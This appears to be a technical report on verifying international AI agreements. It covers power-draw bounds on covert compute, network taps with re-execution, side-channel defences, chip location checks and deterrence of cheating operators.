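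In NVIDIA's test while training a language model, the new power supplies reduced peak demand on the grid by 30%. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Starts to Tackle GPU Power Smoothing with the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that their input was much flatter than that of the old supplies, but their output looked similar, so the swings continued inside the rack. A meter on the GPU side of the supply could therefore record a training cycle that a meter on the grid side barely registers. The *EasyRider* prototype goes further and spreads each change over 30 seconds or more.

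Smoothing also affects faster signals. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, describes capacitors inside servers that keep disturbances lasting microseconds to milliseconds from reaching the rack's supply. These capacitors would probably remove part of the pattern that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at the GPU. Changes below 200 Hz might still reach a meter on the rack, since each cycle takes at least five milliseconds, but none of the classification studies measured whether they do.

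Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the energy store and the GPUs, or on the store itself. To flatten a cycle that repeats every second, the store has to charge and discharge once a second, so its current follows the same cycle. If the store is inside the rack, the verifier's meter has to go inside too.

Moving the meter helps less when the GPUs smooth their own power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps GPUs drawing power during the gaps in training, and reports that training pulses disappeared from a large cluster's total power draw. A meter on a single GPU's cable might then show no drop between steps either. The optimizer update could still leave a recognisable pattern at higher frequencies, but none of the three classification studies reports a test with such software running.

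## Bounding how much computation took place

Some rules depend on how much computation a developer does. For a time, US Executive Order 14110 required reports on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. To check such a rule, a verifier has to know both whether the chips were used for training and how many operations they performed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes compute accounting among six layers of verification. The verifier measures how much AI compute the operator used, then checks that the work the operator declared accounts for nearly all of it. For example, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can show that 700,000 of them went to permitted jobs or idling, at most 20,000 remain for anything else.

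A bound on how much computation took place can help show that a developer did not do something. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the example of a developer who wants to prove that it has trained no model above some size. The developer would have to show that none of its jobs contributed to such a model and that those jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Baker and colleagues consider compute easier to account for than data or algorithms, because AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space.

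A simple way to bound computation relies on company records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed the customer used and the seconds of active use. A dishonest provider could change these numbers, since they would come from its own logs and bills. Baker and colleagues describe three methods that use independent sensors instead.

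### Chip-hours, energy and signatures

One method is to count the hours that chips were active, for instance with an electricity meter on each server, and compare the total with the hours the declared work should have taken. Suppose a chip's peak speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second and the operator declares 1.44 × 10²¹ operations. At 40% of peak speed, that work should take 1,000 chip-hours.

The weak point is the assumed 40% utilization, which is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. If the operator's software reached 50%, the work took only 800 of the 1,000 hours, and the other 200 could have gone to covert compute. But if the verifier assumes 50%, an honest operator that reached only 40% can't account for 200 hours, even though it spent them on permitted work. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%. They suggest assuming the best efficiency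 achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it, although rival states may not want to share the technology needed to do so.

Another method estimates the number of operations from the energy the chips used. Its main weakness is that the energy per operation varies. The verifier also has to allow for recomputation, because chips often calculate intermediate results twice during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier accepts the difference as recomputation, an operator that recomputes nothing could hide 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but if the verifier allows no recomputation, an honest operator can't explain a third of its total. An agreement could ban recomputation, but training would become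 much less efficient. The energy method suits inference better because inference doesn't normally involve recomputation.

The remaining method counts the chip-hours whose physical signature, such as the pattern of power draw over time, matches that of declared work. Baker and colleagues worry that an operator could condense a job into fewer hours without changing its signature, freeing hours for other work. Kimpson's monitor, which compared a GPU's current with recordings of declared work, is close to this method, but the experiment tested whether other work would set off an alarm, not whether the declared work needed all the hours it was given.

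### Why one power reading fits many workloads

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* calculates how much covert compute the energy method could miss. It starts from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the overhead power, which goes to everything except computing, such as leakage current and cooling.

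A meter measures only P. Suppose the overhead is 80 W. A chip performing 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule) draws 280 W. A chip performing 200 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule each also draws 280 W. The second chip performs twice as many operations, but a perfect meter would give the same reading for both, however long it ran.

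The energy per operation depends on four main things. Numbers with more bits need larger circuits, which use more energy. The values of the numbers matter because a circuit uses energy when its bits switch between 0 and 1. Fetching data from distant memory takes more energy than using data stored nearby. Energy also rises with the square of the supply voltage. The operator controls all four, and a power meter doesn't measure them separately.

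Clock speed has no direct effect on r. Doubling the clock speed doubles both the operations per second and the power they use, so each operation uses the same energy. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which increases that energy.

### The energy cap and the capacity cap

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* bounds the covert compute that could have taken place in a fixed period, such as an hour. The bound is the largest amount consistent with the measured energy. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but it knows only a range for the overhead and a range for the energy each declared operation took (r_lo to r_hi joules).

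An honest operator might have had the highest cost per operation and the highest overhead. The verifier therefore can't raise an alarm unless the total energy exceeds what those would add up to. If both were in fact at their lowest, the difference could have gone to covert compute:

spare energy = (r_hi − r_lo) × declared operations + range of overhead energy

Dividing this by r_cov, the least energy a covert operation could need, gives the largest number of covert operations that would fit.

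It is convenient to express everything as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform in the period at peak speed, using the declared number format. Let h be the declared work as a share of capacity. Then

energy cap = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + b,

where b is the range of overhead energy divided by the energy needed to fill the chip's capacity with covert operations. More declared work raises this cap because it adds to the uncertainty about where the energy went.

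Covert compute is also limited by time on the chip, because the declared work takes up at least a share h of the period and leaves at most 1 − h. Chips process some number formats faster than others, so let γ be the chip's peak speed in the covert work's format divided by its peak speed in the declared work's format. The capacity cap is γ(1 − h), and the bound, β, is the smaller of the two caps.

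Suppose a hypothetical chip can perform 100 trillion operations a second, and declared work fills half its capacity (h = 0.5). Each declared operation uses between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules, and each covert one uses at least 0.5, so the relative energy band is (1.4 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 0.8. The overhead is uncertain by 5 W, so b = 0.1. Covert operations can run twice as fast as declared ones, so γ = 2.

The energy cap is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.5. The declared work might draw 20 W less than the verifier has to allow for, and the overhead 5 W less. The spare 25 W is enough for 50 trillion covert operations a second, half the chip's capacity. The capacity cap is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, so β = 0.5, and the chip could have done twice as much work as the operator declared.

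Changing only the amount of declared work gives these results for the same invented chip:

| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy cap | Capacity cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The operator decides how much work to declare, so the verifier can only guarantee the worst case, which is 0.64 for this chip and occurs where the two caps are equal. A chip running declared work at full capacity (h = 1) has no room for anything else, but declared work rarely comes near that level. Baker and colleagues give about 50% of peak speed as a common figure for training.

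β can be greater than 1, since capacity counts operations in the declared format and covert operations may run in a faster one.

### Measurements on the A100

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* measured these quantities on NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU. The declared work was multiplying large tables of 16-bit numbers, which took 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The overhead, including a 5% allowance for measurement error, was about 60 to 101 W, depending on what the chip had been doing beforehand.

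To find how much energy a covert operation uses, the researchers ran the same declared work in a series of ten-second periods and added different amounts of extra work. Each extra operation on 8-bit integers added about 0.53 picojoules, and the bound uses the lower confidence limit of 0.51. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given a figure about 0.26 picojoules higher, because it includes energy the chip uses even without the extra work. That would have made the bound look tighter than it is.

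The A100's published peak speed for 8-bit integers is twice that for 16-bit numbers, so γ = 2. In the worst case, declared work then fills 42% of capacity and β is 1.16. The chip could have performed almost 2.8 covert operations for every declared one without using more energy than an honest operator might have used.

Even this result assumes that the verifier has already checked that the declared work ran in 16-bit format. Across all the formats tested, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, mostly because of the format. Without that check, the verifier would have to allow for the whole range. The energy cap would then be looser than the capacity cap at almost any level of declared work, and the power meter would add very little.

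The figure of 1.16 may overstate what an operator could do. The calculation assumes that the declared work, the covert work and the overhead all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and no one has shown that this is possible on a real chip. It also uses published peak speeds, and with the speeds the researchers reached, the worst case would be 0.91.

They therefore tested how much covert compute they could hide. On another A100, they compared honest runs with runs that did the same declared work plus covert work, matched so that the total energy was about the same. A run passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

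The largest amount of covert work that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, with declared work filling about 0.22, so nearly two-thirds of the operations were undeclared. The repeat that used the most energy was less than 1% below the threshold. The formula allows 0.72 of covert work alongside that amount of declared work, and the researchers hid a little over half of that. The true worst case for an A100 is between 0.41 and 1.16, provided that the measured ranges cover everything an operator could do.

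These results may not hold for a real operator, who could change the clock speed and the voltage with it. The researchers couldn't control the clock speed, which stayed within 3% of a constant value during the main measurements. Changing it might widen the range of energy per declared operation and reduce the energy needed for covert operations.

### How further knowledge tightens the bound

A verifier that knows more about the declared work, or can assume more about the covert work, gets a lower β. Each row of this table also includes the conditions of the rows above it.

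| Added condition | β in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| It has measured the energy of the declared work by running it again, at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Covert operations cost at least as much as those in two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use for the whole period | 0.059 |

Re-execution (running a sample of the declared work again on trusted machines) accounts for most of the reduction. The verifier can measure the energy per declared operation on its own chips instead of allowing for any value between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are identical. The main energy figures agreed to within 2–3% on three more A100s, and the calculation assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules. Nobody has measured the difference between chips of different types. If it were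 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54.

But re-execution achieves this only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. The verifier needs the clock speed to look up the voltage, and without them β stays at about 1. No method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use. One idea is to place an antenna beside the rack, since a circuit that switches at a given frequency also emits radio waves at that frequency.

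The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about what the operator is hiding. The figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which is not useful computation. The researchers also measured part of a real language model processing text, in two configurations, and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. At that rate, the same spare energy would be enough for only about a fifth as many covert operations. The researchers don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, so an operator with more efficient software could exceed the bound.

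Knowing that the chip was in use throughout rules out the low overhead of a cold chip. The overhead then accounts for about 70% of the remaining β. If a trusted sensor at the site measured the overhead directly, β would fall from 0.059 to 0.030.

Without the assumption about useful work, re-execution and a chip in constant use give 0.28. This figure seems a more realistic target for a verifier that solves the clock problem, because the verifier doesn't need to know what the covert work is.

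A weaker assumption is that the covert work uses 16-bit numbers, which the researchers consider likely if the operator is secretly training a frontier model. This assumption alone reduces β from 1.16 to 0.66, and adding re-execution reduces β to 0.23. However, the assumption may not hold for newer chips such as the H100, which can also train with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

An A100 running at its peak 16-bit speed can perform about 10²² operations in a year. If each chip had its own meter, an operator would need at least 8,800 A100s to hide 10²⁶ operations in a year at β = 1.16, about 30,000 at β = 0.34, and about 170,000 at β = 0.059.

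Using a single meter for a whole building would require a new calculation, because each chip has its own limit on spare time and the operator can choose how to spread the declared work among the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* leaves that problem open.

### If the meter or the declaration is false

All these results assume that nobody has falsified the power readings. If someone has, the energy cap is invalid and only the capacity cap remains. For an A100 whose declared work fills a tenth of its capacity, β would then rise from about 0.47 to 1.8.

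The calculation also assumes that the meter has no constant error. The verifier would have to treat any such error as extra uncertainty about the overhead. If the meter could be off by up to 5 W in either direction, the tightest bound would rise from 0.059 to about 0.071.

The researchers took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, telemetry they could trust because they controlled the chip. A verifier's meter on the supply cable would also measure power conversion losses and some of the power used for cooling, which would widen the range of overhead and raise β.

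The other assumption is that the declared work took place. Suppose an operator declares work that would fill 42% of an A100's capacity but runs none of it. The operator could then use all the energy and time set aside for that work for covert compute. By the same reasoning as before, the chip would have enough energy to run covert 8-bit operations at peak speed for the whole period, which is twice as many operations as it could run at 16-bit precision.

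Re-execution can also help confirm a declaration. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest choosing random pairs of consecutive saved versions of a model and repeating the training between them. For inference, the verifier can rerun a random sample of users' questions.

A matching result shows that the declared output is correct, but the operator may have obtained it with less computation than it claims. Baker and colleagues therefore also want the verifier to look for duplicate jobs, inspect the code for calculations that serve no purpose, and check intermediate results. They think inspecting the code would be the hardest.

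Compute accounting and checks on declarations depend on each other. Faking a convincing record of a training run may itself take a lot of computation. A tight limit on undeclared compute leaves an operator less compute to fake one, but the limit is only valid if the declarations are true.

### Recognising work without knowing its amount

A β of 1.16 is consistent with the success of classifiers that identify training from power draw. β depends only on total energy, while Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, for instance, detects patterns in the signal and ignores its overall size.

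Suppose two GPUs run training steps with the same rhythm and power draw, but one performs twice as many operations per step, using half the energy per operation. A classifier would correctly label both workloads as training but could not tell which GPU had done more work. Conversely, a verifier might know exactly how many operations a chip performed without knowing whether they were for training or inference.

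Kimpson's detection rates apply only to a few disguises, none of them adapted to the monitor, whereas β covers every combination of energy-use values within the measured ranges, including some that may be impossible on real hardware.

β is also not a limit on everything that power readings can reveal. In the model behind it, the energy per operation and the overhead can change freely from moment to moment, so the timing of the readings adds nothing to what the total shows about the amount of work. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, and their clocks follow certain rules. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* suggests that a verifier who included these limits in the model could probably get a tighter bound from the full recording, but nobody has calculated it.

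## Monitoring a whole data centre

A power meter can put an upper bound, β, on the covert compute a chip could be running, but it can't show which model answered a user's question or what the question was. An agreement on AI might depend on both. The verifier would also have to monitor tens of thousands of chips at once, and some might be at an undeclared site.

### Six layers of verification

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. They describe six layers of verification that could do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

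| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep a record of what they run | The verifier has to trust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total chip use, and re-execution checks the declared part | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
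| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. As with sensors, using several layers is safer only if they fail for different reasons. The staff-based layers don't quite meet that condition, because an operator that confined a covert project to twenty loyal people would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

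Those staff-based layers are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They published their analysis as a working paper, before formal peer review.

Parts of the on-chip layer are already on sale. Recent NVIDIA chips can sign a statement that they are genuine and that a particular program is running in a protected area, a feature called confidential computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this already works at a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), the start-up Lucid Computing is building software that would use such protected areas to report only a yes or no to questions such as whether a chip is training a model. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as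 a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) calls the existing features a patchwork that would need more research and common standards before it could cover a whole site. Relying on these features also means trusting the company that made the chip, which a rival state may not do.

### One request, from tap to verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a scheme for two states that don't trust each other's chips. The scheme relies mainly on network taps, which engineers could add to existing data centres.

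Suppose somebody asks a model in a monitored data centre to summarise a contract. The request arrives and the answer leaves over the same optical fibre link. A splitter, which is little more than two fused strands of glass, sends a copy of the light to a tap. The tap receives a single stream of bytes that mixes the request with other users' requests, file transfers and maintenance traffic, and it can't identify the contract in that stream.

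The tap cuts the stream into groups of packets and calculates a hash of each group. A hash is a short number of fixed length that depends on every bit of the data. Changing one letter of the contract would give a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, so the contract stays in the building.

The hashes are a cryptographic commitment. The operator keeps the traffic and a list of what it claims each stretch contained. It can't later replace the traffic with something more harmless, because the hashes wouldn't match.

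Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them. If the contract is in the sample, the operator must feed the recorded traffic into an auditing room inside its own data centre. The room's only outside connections are a few controlled links. It holds at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third.

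Each cluster checks that the data match the hash, then reruns the declared model on the question. The heavy computation can run on ordinary, untrusted AI chips. A small, simple computer sends them the question but not the recorded answer, then compares their output with that answer itself. A compromised chip can't return the answer the operator claimed without computing it, because it never receives that answer.

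Re-execution requires a model to give exactly the same answer twice, which doesn't happen automatically. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processed together. Cankaya proposes that the operator record these settings so that the clusters can reproduce the rounding. He has demonstrated exact reproduction with a model of 4 billion weights, using a program that was not designed for speed.

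Software in the auditing room then determines whether the job was inference, whether the model was on an approved list and whether anyone used it for a banned purpose. If all the clusters report no problem, the verifier learns only that the challenged hashes passed, and the contract requires nothing further.

An operator fails a challenge outright if it can't produce data matching the hash. If re-execution produces a different result, the operator may have run something else or recorded the wrong settings, or there may have been a technical fault. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the parties have to investigate.

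The design taps only the links into and out of a group of chips, because the connections inside the group carry far more data and are harder to tap. For inference, a group can be a few hundred chips. A large training run might need taps on the links into and out of the whole cluster, or on the internal connections. Replying to a reader, Cankaya suggested verifying inference first, and auditing models after training until methods for verifying the training itself are ready.

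Chips inside a group could still do covert work and store the results. As an optional check, the verifier can fill all of the group's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable times. An operator that had kept something else in memory would have to fetch the missing pieces from another machine. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds and reaching another server takes one or two microseconds, so a late answer would reveal that the data was stored elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and knows of no experiment that has told two servers apart in this way.

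### Keeping the operator's secrets

The tap and the verifier's cluster handle the contract in plain text, and the verifier may have built them. The operator therefore needs to know that they send out only what the parties agreed to.

A second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic, so any extra data would show up as a mismatch. A tap might also be designed to hide information in the exact timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent that, the operator passes the signal through a relay, which converts the light to electricity and back, and sends the hashes on in batches. Another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the operator hasn't changed anything.

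Both sides need to trust only the splitters, the one-way optical links and the enclosures. None of these contains digital circuits, so inspectors from either side can examine them. Cankaya chose this approach because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the doping of its silicon, which adds no circuitry and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

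The idea of limited disclosure also comes from nuclear verification. A warhead's radiation spectrum reveals secrets about its design, so American laboratories built systems that measure the spectrum inside a closed device and show inspectors only whether the object passed. One of them, CIVET, uses simple hardware that both sides can inspect.

Cankaya's design could still leak a small amount of information. The verifier's cluster could deliberately disagree with the others, and whether it did so on a given day would give the verifier one bit of information. At one bit a day, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about eight and a half months. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum rate of faults and investigate if the rate exceeds it.

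A zero-knowledge proof could replace the auditing room. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs, so no device belonging to the verifier would have to process the contract. These proofs take a lot of computation. One published system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But in an update to the working paper, Cankaya writes that it underestimated how soon such proofs would be practical. Cankaya adds that less invasive ways of capturing evidence than network taps also look promising.

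### When data can bypass the taps

Taps are useful only if all, or nearly all, of the data passes through them. If an operator ran a banned job and sent the result out by a hidden radio, the hashes would still match the ordinary traffic on the fibre, and the operator would pass every challenge.

Data could bypass the monitored fibres as electromagnetic waves, sound or electrical signals, or somebody could carry it out by hand. Blocking all these routes would be very expensive, so in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Cankaya aims to limit leakage to a few kilobits per second.

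The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. To hold a channel 1 GHz wide to 1 kb/s, log₂(1 + S/N) has to be at most one millionth, so S/N has to be at most about 0.0000007. The signal must therefore be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or about 62 decibels below it, since every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.

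The limit applies to any code the operator could invent. But it depends on assumed strengths for the signal and the noise, so the verifier has to make sure that the signal is as weak as assumed. The limit also applies to each channel separately, so ten channels leaking 1 kb/s each would leak 10 kb/s in total.

At 5 kb/s, copying a model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take more than three years. Training that synchronises distant chips requires them to exchange far more data than such a channel can carry. Cankaya considers these rates useless for that kind of training and "borderline useless" for covert inference spread over several sites.

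Text needs much less capacity. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities takes about 17 bits, so 5 kb/s can carry roughly 300 tokens a second, or 25 million a day. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect, and an operator doing this would have to smuggle only questions and answers. A limit of a few kilobits per second is therefore much more effective against model theft than against misuse.

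Cankaya combines four defences. Inspectors look for hidden transmitters, enclosures and filters weaken any signal, jammers add noise, and the verifier uses sensors to check for signals that shouldn't be there. According to MIRI, some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, enough to reduce a signal from 38 decibels above the noise to 62 below it. Those enclosures don't have to let through the cooling air, power cables and fibres that AI racks need, so Cankaya proposes cheaper ones with jammers inside.

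A jammer could also drown out the verifier's own sensors. One solution is to switch the jammer off at moments the operator can't predict and listen during the silence, much as PyCRA does with radar and other active sensors. Alternatively, the verifier can give the sensor an exact copy of the noise to subtract. Ordinary radios have reduced known noise by 39 decibels this way.

Cankaya estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. These figures come from three weeks of research and assume mass production. They leave out guards and inspections, which could cost more than the enclosures. Cankaya also expects the combined defences to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, but nobody has built a prototype to test that.

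### How many samples to check

The verifier can't re-execute every request or take apart every server, so it checks a random sample. If a share p of the items break the rules and each check always detects a violation, n checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of requests are violations, 299 random checks give the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the data centre, so 299 checks are as informative about ten billion requests as about a million. The verifier needs more checks if they can miss violations. If they miss half of the violations they examine, it needs about 600 checks at the 1% rate.

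Cankaya applies the formula to 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. If 100 more GPUs produced zero-knowledge proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model, the verifier could check about 11,000 requests a day. If none of a day's proofs failed, the verifier could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

That still allows almost 5 million forbidden requests a day. If an operator needed only 10,000 a day, the verifier would have about a 0.6% chance of finding one on any given day and about a 90% chance over a year. Random sampling is good at finding large or long-running violations but can easily miss small, short ones.

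Sampling hardware is much more expensive. At Cankaya's assumed price of $4 million per rack, destroying ten racks to look for hidden devices would cost $40 million. The search would have a 65% chance of finding a modified rack if one in ten were modified, but less than a 10% chance if one in a hundred were. Raising the chance to 95% in the second case would mean destroying about $1.2 billion worth of racks. MIRI's survey suggests having inspectors look at most units only superficially, use X-rays to compare parts with their official designs, and destroy mainly parts that are cheap to replace and good places to hide something.

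### What exists so far

Most of the parts exist in some form, but usually for another purpose or at a smaller scale.

| Part | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them, and Deutsche Börse has deployed 60 devices in Frankfurt | A version that can survive attacks by a hostile state |
| Filters for data hidden in network packets | Researchers built one on a programmable switch | A version in fixed circuits |
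| Exact re-execution | Cankaya reproduced a model with 4 billion parameters | Software fast enough for routine use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | One system works for models with 13 billion parameters | Proofs that reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly |
| Memory challenges | Amodo has run first experiments on wiping memory | A test that can tell one server's memory from another's |
| Defences against leaks | Enclosures, filters and jammers exist separately | A combined prototype, and attempts to defeat it |

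The complete design exists only on paper and leaves basic questions open, such as how to install the taps securely and power them. Cankaya published it as a draft in the hope that specialists would correct it. Interest in the field is growing. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss re-execution, analog sensors, zero-knowledge proofs and related methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

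### Where the chips are

A tap covers only chips that the verifier knows about and that haven't moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to keep track of them. Inspectors can already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Or the verifier can confirm roughly where each chip is from its responses to signals.

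Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how the signals work. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can be at most 150 km away. The real distance is usually smaller, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre and the equipment adds delays.

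Reply times can therefore prove that a chip is close to a server, but not that it is far away. A reply within three milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur would put the chip within 450 km, which rules out China but not Singapore.

Engineers have demonstrated the method with NVIDIA's H100. The method's main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's secret signing key, put it in another device near the server, and send the chip somewhere else. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could route the signals through other computers or switch the feature off. Relaying a signal only adds delay, so it can't make a distant chip look close unless the relay also has the key. Switching the feature off is a more serious problem, because the verifier then has to find out whether a chip that doesn't respond has been smuggled or has broken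 down.

The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill would also require manufacturers to report signs that chips had gone to the wrong place, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Besides location signals, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have accepted regular on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips.

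The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Republican congressman Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. His version begins with a government study of which methods could reliably detect smuggling. By July, the Senate was expected to add the act to its own defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). In November, t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026) still described the act as a bill.

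A chip's location is also weak evidence of how it is used. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, which supports the bill, concedes this. A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and the chips will correctly report that they are in Malaysia.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The government relies on paperwork to enforce the rule, and expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers,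 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre could defeat this check by lying about its customers, whereas a scheme like Cankaya's is meant to work even if the operator lies.

### Finding undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to look for an undeclared data centre without the host country's permission. Commercial satellites can photograph details smaller than a metre, which may be enough to recognise large cooling units. Infrared cameras can detect heat from the chips. Power grid data can show a large load that no declared factory or data centre explains.

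The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections. But heat and electricity use aren't specific to AI, since aluminium smelters and data centres that store films also draw a lot of power. Wasil and colleagues expect that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations, and that operators could make a site harder to recognise.

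Secret data centres are harder to find if the chips are split across many sites. Suppose each chip draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling. A site with 100,000 chips would need 150 MW, which few buildings use. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would need 7.5 MW per site, about as much as an ordinary factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the time they are made rather than relying on a search for secret buildings, because better methods for distributed training may let many small sites work as one. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the verifier would have few places to watch.

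Chip tracking has gaps too. If factories had made ten million chips and the verifier could account for 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing. The Atlantic Council cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced GPUs into China in 2024. Wasil and colleagues also suggest monitoring customs records and large payments, which might show where missing chips went. An employee might report them too.

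### Deterring an operator that wants to stay hidden

Ordinary computer security favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Cankaya argues that verification reverses this. An operator that has signed an agreement wants to look compliant, so one detected violation can ruin its plan. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call such a party a covert adversary. It has no reason to cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught exceeds the expected gain.

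Even weak checks can deter repeated cheating. If each covert job had a 1% chance of detection, an operator that ran 300 of them would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. This assumes that the chance of detecting each job is independent of the others. A state could undermine that assumption by building a copy of the monitoring system, practising against it in secret and attacking the real one only with a method that had worked every time. Cankaya acknowledges this risk, but hopes that the attacker would find it hard to defeat every layer of monitoring at once.

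Deterrence also depends on how much a violator could gain. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain to deter cheating. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) notes that a large enough lead in AI might give a country a lasting advantage over everyone else. A government that expected this from a single covert training run might accept almost any penalty. Daley concludes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where there isn't one.

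### Deciding what an anomaly means

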